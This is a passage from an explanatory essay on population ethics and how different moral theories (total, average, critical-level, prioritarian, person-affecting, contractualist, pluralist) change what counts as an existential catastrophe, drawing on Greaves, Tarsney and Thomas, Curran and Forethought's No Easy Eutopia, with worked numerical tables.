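Lives at welfare 1 might be delightful but very short, rather than dreary. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of digital beings that someone runs to do one task and then shuts down. On a critical-level theory, a future full of such beings could have negative value even if they were all happy.

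Some philosophers want a compromise between the total and average views. On a variable-value theory, extra lives make a small population better but matter less and less as the population grows. One version multiplies average welfare by *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of lives and *k* sets the scale at which extra lives stop mattering much. If *k* is 10<sup>12</sup>, the plateau loses only 1% of the value, but if *k* is 10<sup>18</sup>, it loses 99.99%. Whether the plateau counts as an existential catastrophe therefore depends on *k*, and it is hard to see what could settle *k* to within a factor of a million.

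Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. In the simplest version, a life's value is a function of its welfare that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. A life at 10 then counts for about 3.16 and a life at 1 for 1, so the crowded future is worth more than three times as much as the expected one. Under prioritarianism, which many people adopt out of concern for the worst off, the arrival of the crowded future is therefore an existential eucatastrophe.

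### Theories that count fewer people, or other goods

On the simplest person-affecting theory, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody who exists in any case. None of the 10<sup>20</sup> future people exists yet, so the plateau and the crowded future involve no loss if they begin after everyone now alive has died. Extinction now would harm existing people: if eight billion people each lose 5 units of welfare by dying early, the total loss is 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> units, compared with 10<sup>21</sup> on the total view.

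People who hold such theories often say that creating a happy person is neutral, but this can't mean that it leaves the world exactly as good as before. Suppose the same people could live at welfare level 10, live at level 1 or never live. If never living were exactly as good as each of the others, living at level 1 would be exactly as good as living at level 10, even though they would all be much better off at level 10. Some defenders reply that certain outcomes can't be compared, or that an outcome's value depends on which alternatives are available. If either is true, there may be no single number to put into Greaves's inequality.

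Many people also believe that it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one. On a simple version of this view, any large future is bad overall, because some lives will be miserable and the happy ones can't make up for them. On other versions, happy lives can cancel out miserable ones but add no value beyond that.

Suffering-focused theories give suffering much more weight than happiness, whoever experiences it. The example has not included any suffering so far, so suppose that one life in a hundred in each future is at −10. On the strictest theory, which counts only suffering, the expected future is worth −10<sup>19</sup> and the crowded future is ten times as bad. The plateau has a millionth of the suffering, so it is much better than the expected future, and extinction is best. On a milder theory, the future is worth having as long as suffering counts less than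 99 times as much as happiness.

So far the welfare numbers have represented happiness. On an objective-list theory, a good life also needs things like knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, whether or not they make it more pleasant. Forethought points out that theories of wellbeing mostly agree in practice today, because education, health and money tend to promote everything on the list. An advanced civilisation could design new kinds of minds that have some of these goods without the others. It might fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. A hedonist, who thinks only experience has value, might consider this future ideal and think it a waste to spend the same resources on a civilisation of scholars and friends.

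If the people in the crowded future have their small pleasures but no knowledge or friendship, an objective-list theorist might score each life at 0.05 instead of 1. The crowded future then loses 95% of the value, even if we add up the value of every life, as on the total view.

| Theory | Loss from the plateau | Loss from the crowded future | Extinction now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 99.9999% | None | 100% |
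| Average view, ignoring past people | None | 90% | 100%, if an empty future scores 0 |
| Average view, counting past people | 0.1% | 129% | 100% |
| Critical-level view, level 2 | 99.9999% | 225% | 100% |
| Variable-value view, *k* = 10<sup>12</sup> | 1% | 90% | 100% |
| Variable-value view, *k* = 10<sup>18</sup> | 99.99% | 90% | 100% |
| Prioritarian view, square root | 99.9999% | None (a gain of 216%) | 100% |
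| Person-affecting view, present people only | None | None | 100% of a far smaller amount |
| Only suffering counts | None (a great improvement) | Ten times as bad as expected | The best outcome |
| Objective-list view, adding up lives | 99.9999% | 95%, if the lives lack the listed goods | 100% |

(Some moral views refuse to add up lives in any of these ways, and don't fit in the table at all.)

Extinction scores 100% in most rows only because Greaves's measure defines it that way. The percentage doesn't show how bad extinction is under each theory, and how bad it is affects what else counts as an existential catastrophe.

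### What happens at the last death

Torres divides views about extinction into three kinds, which differ over a catastrophe that kills more and more people over the course of a week. Nearly everybody agrees that it gets worse as the deaths mount, but they disagree about what happens when the last person dies. On a further-loss view, the badness leaps because the whole future is lost. On an equivalence view, it levels off because nobody is left to be harmed. On a pro-extinctionist view, things start to improve, although most people who hold such a view would condemn the killing.

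The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, but he accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. He would even allow creating some extra people to make the decline easier for the last generations. Simon Knutsson, another writer Torres discusses, calls an empty world the best possible world but won't call it good.

It also matters which further loss someone has in mind. Günther Anders, a philosopher of the nuclear age, thought extinction would bring a "second death" to everyone who had already died, since nobody would remember them. Someone who cared most about this loss would think extinction terrible but wouldn't see the same loss in the plateau, where people keep remembering their ancestors for a million years.

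On an equivalence view, extinction is a much lower benchmark, so more events are "as bad as extinction". On the person-affecting theory above, painless extinction is a loss of 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> units. A war that kills five billion people, each of whom loses 5 units, causes a loss 62.5% as large. At a threshold of 50%, the war is an existential catastrophe even if humanity recovers completely within two centuries. On the total view, the same war destroys one part in 40 billion of the future's value. Greaves's requirement that the loss be permanent would exclude the war, but only by adding a condition unrelated to how bad the war is.

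The same thing happens on a critical-level theory if the critical level is high. Suppose it is 9.9, so that a life at 10 counts for only 0.1. If everyone's welfare falls from 10 to 9.94, the future loses 60% of its value. This would be an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50%, even though hardly anyone living through the change would notice it.

The benchmark can even fall to zero. Torres notes that people with an equivalence view may disagree about whether an instant, painless extinction would be bad. Followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus hold that death isn't bad for the person who dies. If they also think that nothing is lost afterwards, then no value is lost in such an extinction, and half of that loss is also zero. Any event that makes the world worse, such as one person's toothache, then satisfies the inequality.

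In an early talk, *Extinction risk and population ethics*, Greaves (2016) contrasted a "dismissive" attitude to extinction with a "serious" one, considered average, total and person-affecting views, and concluded that the serious attitude was correct. If she is right, these very low benchmarks reflect mistakes about value rather than faults in the definition. But people who disagree with her still can't use the definition to say what they mean.

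### When the future is worth less than nothing

Suppose the future has an expected value of −10, with extinction at 0 and a threshold of 50%. An event counts as an existential catastrophe if it reduces expected value by more than

0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5.

An event that changes nothing reduces expected value by 0, which is more than −5, so it qualifies as an existential catastrophe. An event that improves the future from −10 to −6 also qualifies, because it reduces expected value by −4. Only very large improvements don't qualify. Extinction is one of these, because it raises expected value by 10, which is a reduction of −10.

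Greaves sets this case aside by assuming that premature extinction would be enormously bad. For people who reject that assumption because humans harm other animals, she suggests taking the benchmark from the value of human lives alone. If future human lives are worth 100 and the harm to animals is −110, the future as a whole is worth −10. But at a threshold of 50%, an event must now do more than 50 units of harm to count as an existential catastrophe. An event that changes nothing no longer counts, and neither does extinction, but a vast expansion of factory farming might.

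Someone who thinks the future is bad for other reasons would need to change the definition in a different way. If only suffering counts, for instance, human lives have no positive value to use as a benchmark. An event could instead count as an existential catastrophe if it increases expected suffering by at least half.

Respected philosophers have voiced similar opinions. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, quotes the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor's remark that the rest of the living world would probably greet our extinction with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'" In the last book he published in his lifetime, Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Mogensen comments that this is much weaker than saying they will, and that Ord, too, writes about humanity's potential without predicting that humanity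 will fulfil it.

For pessimists of this kind, the definitions by potential and by expected value can give opposite answers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future worth 100 and a 90% chance of one worth −30. The expected value is −17, so extinction would be an improvement. But extinction would also destroy any chance of the good future, and on one reading of "potential", that chance was all the potential humanity had. A pessimist can therefore regret extinction as a loss of potential while thinking it leaves the world better off on balance.

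Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted their definition to cover all extinction events. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, observes that it doesn't guarantee this, since a future with no value is still better than one that consists mostly of suffering. Rozendal thinks it is wise, though perhaps unintended, that the definition leaves open whether extinction is an existential catastrophe. Preventing a large loss of expected value is good by definition, so whether we should prevent existential catastrophe is no longer a real question, though whether we should prevent extinction still is.

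Even a pessimist may have reason to answer yes in practice. Rozendal argues that most of the things that could cause extinction could also cause a lesser catastrophe, which would probably leave the survivors with a worse future. Suppose the future is worth −10 now and −12 after a pandemic that humanity survives. If one such pandemic in ten would kill everyone, preventing a pandemic is worth

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 units.

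The answer changes if more than one in six pandemics would kill everyone. A pessimist should therefore care more about preventing pandemics that would almost certainly leave survivors than about preventing those that might not.

### Why the size of the universe matters

The philosopher John Broome writes that total and average utilitarianism differ most over extinction. His claim, which seems obvious from the table, depends on leaving most of the universe out of the average.

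In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) call a theory additive if each life contributes separately to the value of the world. The total, critical-level and prioritarian views are additive, while the average and variable-value views are not. In their example, ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we could either raise everyone to 2 or create new people at 1.5. On the average view, raising everyone to 2 is better no matter how many new people we could create, because the average with new people stays below 1.5.

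The result changes if there are also 10<sup>20</sup> other people, at an average of 0, whom our choice doesn't affect. Raising everyone else to 2 then brings the overall average to about 2 parts in 10 billion. Creating a trillion people at 1.5 brings it to about 151 parts in 10 billion, which is about 75 times as high, so the average view now favours creating them.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If a background population of *Z* people has an average welfare of *c*, then adding *n* people at welfare *w* changes the average by

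*n*(*w* − *c*)/(*Z* + *n*).

When *Z* is much larger than *n*, the denominator is nearly constant, so each new person contributes an amount proportional to *w* − *c*. This is a critical-level theory whose critical level is the average welfare of the background population. Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value views also approach this theory, and that several egalitarian theories come to resemble prioritarian ones.

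They think the real background population is very large. By their deliberately low estimates, at least 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> vertebrates have lived over the last 500 million years. The universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part humanity could ever reach, so if there are many other civilisations, almost all of them belong to the background.

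To see how this affects the value of preventing an existential catastrophe, they imagine a present generation of ten billion people with an average welfare of 1, a possible future of 10<sup>17</sup> people with an average welfare of 2, a background average of 0 and a 50% risk. The table converts their results into the average welfare that the present generation could give up, on the average view, to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

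| Size of the background population | Sacrifice worth making |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 |
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.000004 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.02 |
| Any size, on the matching critical-level theory | 0.02 |

The average view gives hardly any reason to make sacrifices for future generations if there is no background population, but if there is a large one, it supports giving up 2% of everyone's welfare for a tiny reduction in risk.

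Including 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> past vertebrates at an average of 0 also changes the average view's verdicts on the plateau and the crowded future. The loss from the plateau rises from 0 to 99.9999%, and the loss from the crowded future falls from 90% to 60%. With a background population of 10<sup>23</sup>, the loss from the crowded future falls to less than 1%, and the average and total views give the same verdicts on all three outcomes.

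That agreement relies on the background average being close to 0, which is plausible if the background is mostly small animals with short lives. If it is mostly advanced aliens, Tarsney and Thomas think the average could be anything. If the aliens average 3, the crowded future is worse than extinction. If they average 12, even the expected future, with everyone at 10, lowers the average, so humanity's future has negative value. The average view therefore implies that whether our extinction would be a catastrophe depends on how happy people are in galaxies we can never visit. This is hard to believe, and many readers will take it as a reason to reject the view.

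A defender might shrink the background, perhaps by giving less weight to simple animals. But if each mouse-like mammal counts for a fiftieth of a person, there are still about 10<sup>16</sup> in the background, and weighting them by both lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex leaves 10<sup>13</sup>. A defender could also consider only those whom our actions could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that we would then no longer be trying to make the world as a whole better. They also show that two people who followed this rule at different times could work against each other. In their example, the first creates a life at −1 instead of one at 0, only because this will lead the second to make a better choice later.

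Not every theory becomes additive in a large universe. Tarsney and Thomas describe one that gives each person less weight the better off they are compared with everyone else, with the weights shrinking towards zero. On this theory, adding one excellent life just below the best in the background population can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it. They call this the "Snobbish Conclusion" and say that it seems crazy.

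### Averaging over the theories

Someone unsure which theory is right might try to average over them, as we do with uncertain outcomes, weighting the value under each theory by the probability that the theory is right. People with the same degrees of confidence in each theory would then get the same expected value and the same list of existential catastrophes.

Forethought's essay tries this with three utilitarian theories, giving each a probability of one third. The theories differ on whether there is a limit to how good or bad the world can be. "Common-sense utopia" is a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and very happy lives, mostly near the Earth.

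| Theory | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Limits on both good and bad | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Limit on good only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.533.

If the best feasible future had been certain, getting common-sense utopia instead would be a loss of 47%, just short of an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50%. Someone who gave the theory without limits a probability of 40%, and split the rest evenly among the other theories, would put the loss at 52%, which is above the threshold.

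The calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three theories. The theories themselves don't require this. Each theory specifies how its own differences in value compare with one another, but not how they compare with differences on another theory, much as a price list in pounds and another in yen don't give the exchange rate.

The essay compares a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we treat near-best as best and dystopia as the worst feasible future, the safe option has a value of 0.53 on the table's scale. The ambitious option has a value of about −333, which is so low because of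 the −10,000 in the table's last row.

We could instead match the theories in pairs. Suffering seems to be equally bad on the theory without limits and the theory with a limit only on good, so −1 in the first row should equal −10,000 in the last. The good futures seem to be equally good on the two theories with limits. To satisfy both conditions, we have to divide every number in the second and third rows by 10,000. The safe option is then worth about 0.017 and the ambitious one about 0.167, so the ambitious option is ten times as good.

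A third method gives every theory the same spread of values over some standard range of outcomes, so that no theory has higher stakes than another in general. Using this method, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the safe option only slightly better than the other.

They reject the scale in the table because it depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the theory without limits, this meant that the best feasible future was vastly better than previously thought. If its value were still set at 1, that theory would have less than a billionth of its former weight in choices about anything of a fixed size. It would be very odd if a discovery about galaxies made a moral theory almost irrelevant to decisions on Earth. They don't claim to have found the right scale.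 They also consider only theories that can rank every pair of prospects, which excludes some person-affecting views.

The difficulty is worse when theories disagree about whether the future is good at all. Rozendal considers uncertainty between the total view and asymmetric views that give special weight to suffering, and points out that a large population raises the stakes on both. The future in which one life in a hundred is at −10 is worth 9.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> on the total view and −10<sup>19</sup> on the theory that counts only suffering. If a unit of suffering matters equally on both, someone who finds the theories equally likely should think the future very good. If instead the stakes of humanity's survival are equal on both, the two values cancel out exactly for that person. Someone 51% confident in the theory that counts only suffering would then give the future a negative value,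 and doing nothing would once again count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's inequality.

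## Moral views that do not add up value across people

Averaging over moral theories works only for theories that assign a number to each possible future, and many people's moral views don't obviously do this. Someone who would save one life rather than cure any number of headaches isn't comparing totals of value, and neither is someone who thinks humanity must not die out because of what it owes the dead.

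Greaves's inequality requires numerical values, and Forethought's essay derives them from choices between gambles. Suppose someone thinks a permanent regime is exactly as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of a free future and an 80% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and the free future 1, the regime is worth 0.2. People can compare gambles this way without adding up anybody's wellbeing.

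The method works only if the people answering can rank any two gambles and their rankings don't go round in a circle. Some gamble between the free future and extinction must also be exactly as good as the regime. A further condition, independence, says that mixing the same outcome into two gambles doesn't change which is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a view can meet these conditions without being consequentialist, because people can rank outcomes and still think it is sometimes wrong to bring about the best one. But a view that leaves some outcomes unranked can't have a value function of this kind.

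### Ten patients or a hundred million citizens

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a philanthropist called Arthur, who can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten people from death. Alternatively, he can fund AI safety research to protect a country of 100 million people, who all have a one in a million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that chance. In expectation it would save

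100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives,

five times as many as the treatment. A small reduction in extinction risk has the same structure, with the whole world in place of one country.

Contractualism, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran explains two restrictions on objections to a principle. People may object only to what the principle does to them personally, not to its effect on total wellbeing, and we have to compare their objections one at a time. If Arthur funds the research, each patient can object to nearly certain death. If he pays for the treatment, each citizen can object to an extra one-in-two-million chance of death. Each patient's objection is far stronger than any citizen's, so Arthur should pay for the treatment, however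 many citizens there are.

To show why someone might refuse to add up objections, Curran imagines a bystander who can stop a train before it hits an unconscious man. Stopping it would make the passengers late. It seems wrong to let the man die no matter how many passengers there are, and no single person suffers the sum of all the delays.

Comparing people strictly one at a time also has unwelcome results, such as saving one person from death rather than ten from quadriplegia. Many philosophers therefore prefer limited aggregation, on which smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if each is serious enough to be "relevant" to it. For example, ten cases of quadriplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

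To decide whether a tiny risk of death is relevant to a nearly certain death, Curran suggests asking whether you could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller harm if bearing it would save somebody else from the larger one. Suppose a child is choking on the other side of a road, and anyone who crosses has a very small chance of being hit by a car. Most people would say that you have to cross. If they're right, the citizens' tiny risks aren't relevant, and limited aggregation also implies that Arthur should save the patients.

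### Judging by prospects and judging by outcomes

That argument is *ex ante*, because it is based on each person's prospects. Arthur could instead judge *ex post*, by considering the people who would die, whoever they are. It then matters whether the citizens' risks are independent.

If the citizens' risks are independent, as with a disease that strikes people at random, about 100 citizens will die without the research and about 50 with it. Contractualists usually allow saving the greater number when everyone faces the same harm, so Arthur may save the 50 citizens rather than the ten patients.

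But an AI catastrophe would kill all of the citizens or none of them, so there is no possible outcome in which 50 die. Curran therefore counts 100 million complaints of death, but reduces the strength of each by 99.99995%, the chance that the research makes no difference. Arthur is almost certain that saving the patients will not lead to anyone else's death, so Curran thinks that even limited aggregation favours doing so.

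| How Arthur compares the options | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up expected lives saved | Research | Research |
| Contractualism or limited aggregation, by prospects | Treatment | Treatment |
| Contractualism or limited aggregation, by outcomes | Research | Treatment |

One could try to avoid the result in the bottom right corner by deciding which complaints are relevant *before* discounting them for how unlikely the harm is. All 100 million complaints of death would then count. Curran replies that we could then never let planes fly over an island with one inhabitant, because a possible death would outweigh any amount of convenience, however unlikely a crash was.

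It isn't obvious which way of judging is better. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, adapts a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which a million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine fails at random in 1% of children. Another protects everyone from the disease but kills 10,000 children with a particular gene, and doctors know who they are. Both leave 10,000 children dead, but the first seems better because no child faces certain death, which supports judging by prospects.

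Curran gives a case that supports the opposite view. Exactly one person in a million will die of a disease, and nobody knows who. A pill would prevent the death but make everyone nauseous, and for each person the nausea is worse than a one in a million risk of dying. Judged by each person's prospects, the pill is in nobody's interest, although somebody will certainly die without it.

Both ways of judging also seem to rule out sensible precautions. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. The government can protect the city or pay to treat one dying man, but not both. By the reasoning in Arthur's case, it should treat the man, even though protecting the city would save 5,000 lives in expectation.

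Curran admits that this is hard to accept, and suggests judging whole programmes of disaster prevention by their outcomes. If each of 9,200 projects has an independent 0.05% chance of saving a city, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will. It would take 9.2 million projects like the AI research, each with a one in two million chance of success, to reach 99%. Curran acknowledges problems with this reply. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives still seems worthwhile, but a 70% chance of death is a weaker complaint than certain death. Limited aggregation helps with this problem. One could also justify a useless project by adding it to a successful programme.

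Curran's argument depends on how little a project reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. If a treaty would cut the chance of extinction this century from 20% to 10%, each of eight billion people could object that their chance of death would be 10 percentage points higher without it. Under limited aggregation, those objections might well add up.

### A catastrophe without an overriding duty

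Arthur can pay for the treatment and still agree that the deaths of 100 million people would be a catastrophe. Whether an event is terrible is a different question from what people must give up to prevent it. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and MacAskill, similarly distinguishes the claim that the best options are usually those with the best long-run effects from the claim that people ought to choose them. Heikkinen reports that Greaves and MacAskill think the most plausible objections to adding up harms concern only what people ought to do. Someone with such objections can use the expected-value definition unchanged.

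Greaves and MacAskill also argue that moral restrictions no longer apply when enough value is at stake. For example, you may lie to a murderer to save ten lives. Heikkinen replies that it matters how the stakes are divided among people. Preventing every broken fingernail in the history of the universe might do an enormous amount of good in total, but someone who objects to adding up value across people would still not let a person die to achieve it.

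Heikkinen suggests that preventing extinction may be a little like preventing broken fingernails. It allows a vast number of people to exist, but existing is plausibly a smaller benefit to each of them than escaping extreme poverty is to a poor person. If so, relieving poverty now could come first even if extinction would destroy far more value. Heikkinen concludes that people who want to prioritize the long-run future would do better to argue against such views than to try to accommodate them.

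A strict contractualist may not rank outcomes at all, and so may have no values to put into the inequality. Greaves says that people who dislike expected value can use another measure of how good a prospect is. The obvious candidate, measuring how bad an event is by the largest loss that any one person suffers, fails because it would count the death of one baby as an existential catastrophe. In painless extinction, a newborn baby suffers the largest loss, a whole life, and a single baby who dies tonight suffers the same loss.

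Limited aggregation avoids that result by letting deaths add up, but its rankings can be circular. Perhaps ten cases of quadriplegia are worse than one death, and a million lost fingers are worse than ten cases of quadriplegia, but no number of lost fingers is worse than one death. No assignment of numerical values to these harms can fit all three judgements, so someone with these views would have to take a theory of value from elsewhere to use the inequality.

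### Goods that cannot be compared

A pluralist about value thinks there are several basic goods, such as happiness, knowledge and justice, and may deny that they have a common unit. If one future has great happiness and no science, and another has great science and modest happiness, a pluralist might think that neither is better. That doesn't make them equally good. If they were, one extra happy afternoon would make the happy future better than the scientific one, and the pluralist may not think so.

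If humanity was heading for the scientific future and gets the happy one instead, there is no single number for the fraction of value lost. But the pluralist may still be able to rank some gambles. Suppose the happy future is clearly better than a 40% chance of the scientific future with extinction otherwise, but the pluralist can't rank it against any higher chance. Then the loss is at most 60%, and there may be no loss at all. The change isn't an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 90% loss of value, but if the threshold is 50%, there is no answer to whether it is one.

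Other cases are clear despite the incomparability. Suppose humanity instead ends up permanently drugged and idle. The pluralist thinks this is better than a 2% chance of the scientific future and worse than an 8% chance, but can't rank it against anything in between. The loss is then between 92% and 98%, which passes both thresholds. Pluralists can therefore use the definition if they accept that it won't clearly classify some events either way. Greaves already accepts this where the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities.

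In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary argues that it is a mistake to measure wellbeing from a detached "point of view of the universe", because we can't recognise an injustice without understanding its history and the society that produced it. On this view, whether adding happy people makes the world better is an empty question. Someone who agrees can't use a definition by expected value, but can still call a future terrible. Crary herself condemns some longtermists for treating climate change as less urgent because it probably wouldn't kill everyone.

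### Reasons against extinction that are not about lost wellbeing

Many objections to extinction, like some of Ord's reasons for protecting humanity's potential, have little to do with how much wellbeing would be lost. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four possible objections: extinction would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause psychological trauma. Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. If everyone happily decided not to have children, a contractualist might therefore have no objection to extinction. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) dispute this argument's assumptions about merely possible people.

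Greaves cites the philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Stefan Riedener for reasons that aren't about wellbeing. Scheffler asks us to imagine knowing that everyone will die soon after our own deaths. Many activities, such as seeking a cure for cancer, might then seem pointless, because much of their value depends on people who come after us. This loss would begin when people learned that the end was coming, so an extinction that took everyone by surprise would largely avoid it.

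Riedener starts from the ethics of Thomas Aquinas and argues that driving ourselves extinct would be a form of hubris and a failure to fulfil our God-given nature. Extinction by an asteroid that nobody could stop would involve no hubris, but a definition based only on lost value treats the two extinctions alike because they destroy the same amount of value.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has "final value", or value for its own sake, and the right response to that value is to sustain humanity. *Why prevent human extinction?* likens this final value to that of natural wonders. People who love the Grand Canyon want to preserve it but needn't want a dozen more canyons. Someone who values humanity in this way likewise has a strong reason to prevent extinction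 but may not mind if the population stays small.

The implications of this reason are less clear if humanity survives in a terrible state. In a paper abstract on the Queen's University website, Owen Clifton raises a related problem for utilitarians. Postponing extinction seems to matter enormously if the future is a utopia but not if it is a dystopia, yet a dystopia could contain more happiness in total. Clifton considers whether the value of rational activity would explain the difference.

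We might also owe it to past generations to avoid extinction. *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), by Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, argues that it would be wrong to cause human extinction even if everyone alive agreed to it. Our ancestors gave up lives and livelihoods for the good of posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that the idea of realising the benefits of a sacrifice is ambiguous. For example, if a soldier died so that the next generation would be free, and it was free, one could say the sacrifice had already achieved its purpose. Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument rests on the unsupported assumption that being brought into existence has important benefits.

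### Catastrophe by every standard, or by any

People who can't agree on one measure of value could use a list of standards. They could define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes a grave and lasting loss by *every* standard on the list, or as one that does so by *at least one*. The table applies both definitions to a painless extinction that nobody chose and to Torres's billion-year plateau.

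| Standard | Painless extinction | Stable plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | Grave loss | Grave loss, if humanity could have settled space |
| What each person can object to | Grave loss, since everyone dies early | Little or no loss |
| Humanity's survival for its own sake | Grave loss | No loss |
| Knowledge and the arts | Grave loss | Disputed, since past work survives but progress stops |
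| **Grave by every standard?** | Yes | No |
| **Grave by any standard?** | Yes | Yes, if humanity could have settled space |

If an event must be a grave loss by every moral standard to count as an existential catastrophe, few events qualify, but people with very different values would all want to prevent them. A single standard by which an event is not a grave loss is enough to exclude it. If we add the view that only suffering counts, painless extinction no longer qualifies, because it is an improvement by that standard. Extinction that everyone freely chose would also be excluded, because nobody would object to it.

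If an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe whenever any one moral standard says it does, the definition can become too broad to be useful. Forethought notes that widespread settlement of space might be a moral catastrophe from some environmentalist perspectives, while other people would see an unsettled universe as a waste of most possible value. If both standards count, an existential catastrophe is certain whatever humanity does, and Maxipok gives no guidance.

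A compromise would be to require a grave loss by most of the standards, but the result would still depend on who chose the standards. It may be more useful to report a figure for each version. In the earlier imaginary study of four possible outcomes, only extinction, which had a 2% chance, is a grave loss by all four standards in the table. The dictatorship is not, because humanity survives under it. Existential risk is therefore 2% if an event has to be grave by every standard. If one standard is enough, the risk could be as high as 37%, the combined chance of all four outcomes. This higher figure counts the successors as a loss for people who want *Homo sapiens* to survive. The plateau, which had a 20% chance, accounts for more than half of the gap between the two figures.

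## Whether a good but ordinary future would count as a catastrophe

People disagree about whether the stable plateau would be a catastrophe because life there would be pleasant, and it looks like a failure only when compared with something far better. The same comparison can make much better futures look like failures too. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time are wonderfully happy. They can live on Earth or elsewhere, choose among many cultures and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science keeps advancing safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that even this might fall far short of what humanity could achieve.

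### What counts as a great future

They compare futures with the best feasible future, which is as good as humanity would get if things went exceptionally well. Formally, it is at the 99.99th percentile, so there is only one chance in 10,000 of anything better. They give it a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A future is "near-best", or a "eutopia", if it is worth at least 0.9, and "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5.

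Gambles again define these numbers. If common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

Suppose humanity survives, but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those may be. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory of value "fussy" if it makes a mostly great future very unlikely in that case, with a chance below 1%, for example. On an "easygoing" theory, many different futures would be mostly great. They think most plausible theories are fussy, so humanity probably wouldn't reach a mostly great future by accident.

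### How one flaw could spoil a good future

Many people think a single flaw ruins much of the present world's value, though they disagree about which flaw. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year. People who care equally about people in all countries point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. People can hold any of these views without thinking the world is worse than extinction, or even that it is getting worse.

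Wealth and freedom wouldn't necessarily remove such flaws. A rich society might own digital minds as we own software, which could be a grave wrong even if the minds enjoyed their work. But giving them full rights could also be bad on some reasonable moral views. If they multiplied faster than humans, they would soon have most of the votes, and someone who thinks distinctively human values matter might regard the result as an almost total loss.

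Other flaws are easier to overlook. A mostly liberal society might ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. It might fill the universe with copies of one excellent life, although variety matters. Or it might be too impatient. Decision-makers in 2100 who discount each later year by 2% would give up half a unit of value in every year from 2300 onwards to gain one extra unit in 2101. Over a million years, the loss would be about half a million units.

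The people living in these futures might be perfectly content, especially if they could redesign their own desires, but that wouldn't show that little was missing.

### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how one flaw can remove so much of the future's value. In it, the value of the future is the product of *N* independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the value of the future averages 0.5<sup>*N*</sup>, which shrinks quickly as *N* grows.

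| Number of factors | Mean value | Top-quartile future (75th percentile) | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

With five factors, a future better than three quarters of the alternatives is worth 0.034. The future at the formal benchmark, the 99.99th percentile, is worth about 0.64, so a mostly great future has to be worth at least half that, or 0.32, and only about 0.6% of futures are. A future with the same score on every factor would need about 0.8 on each to reach 0.32.

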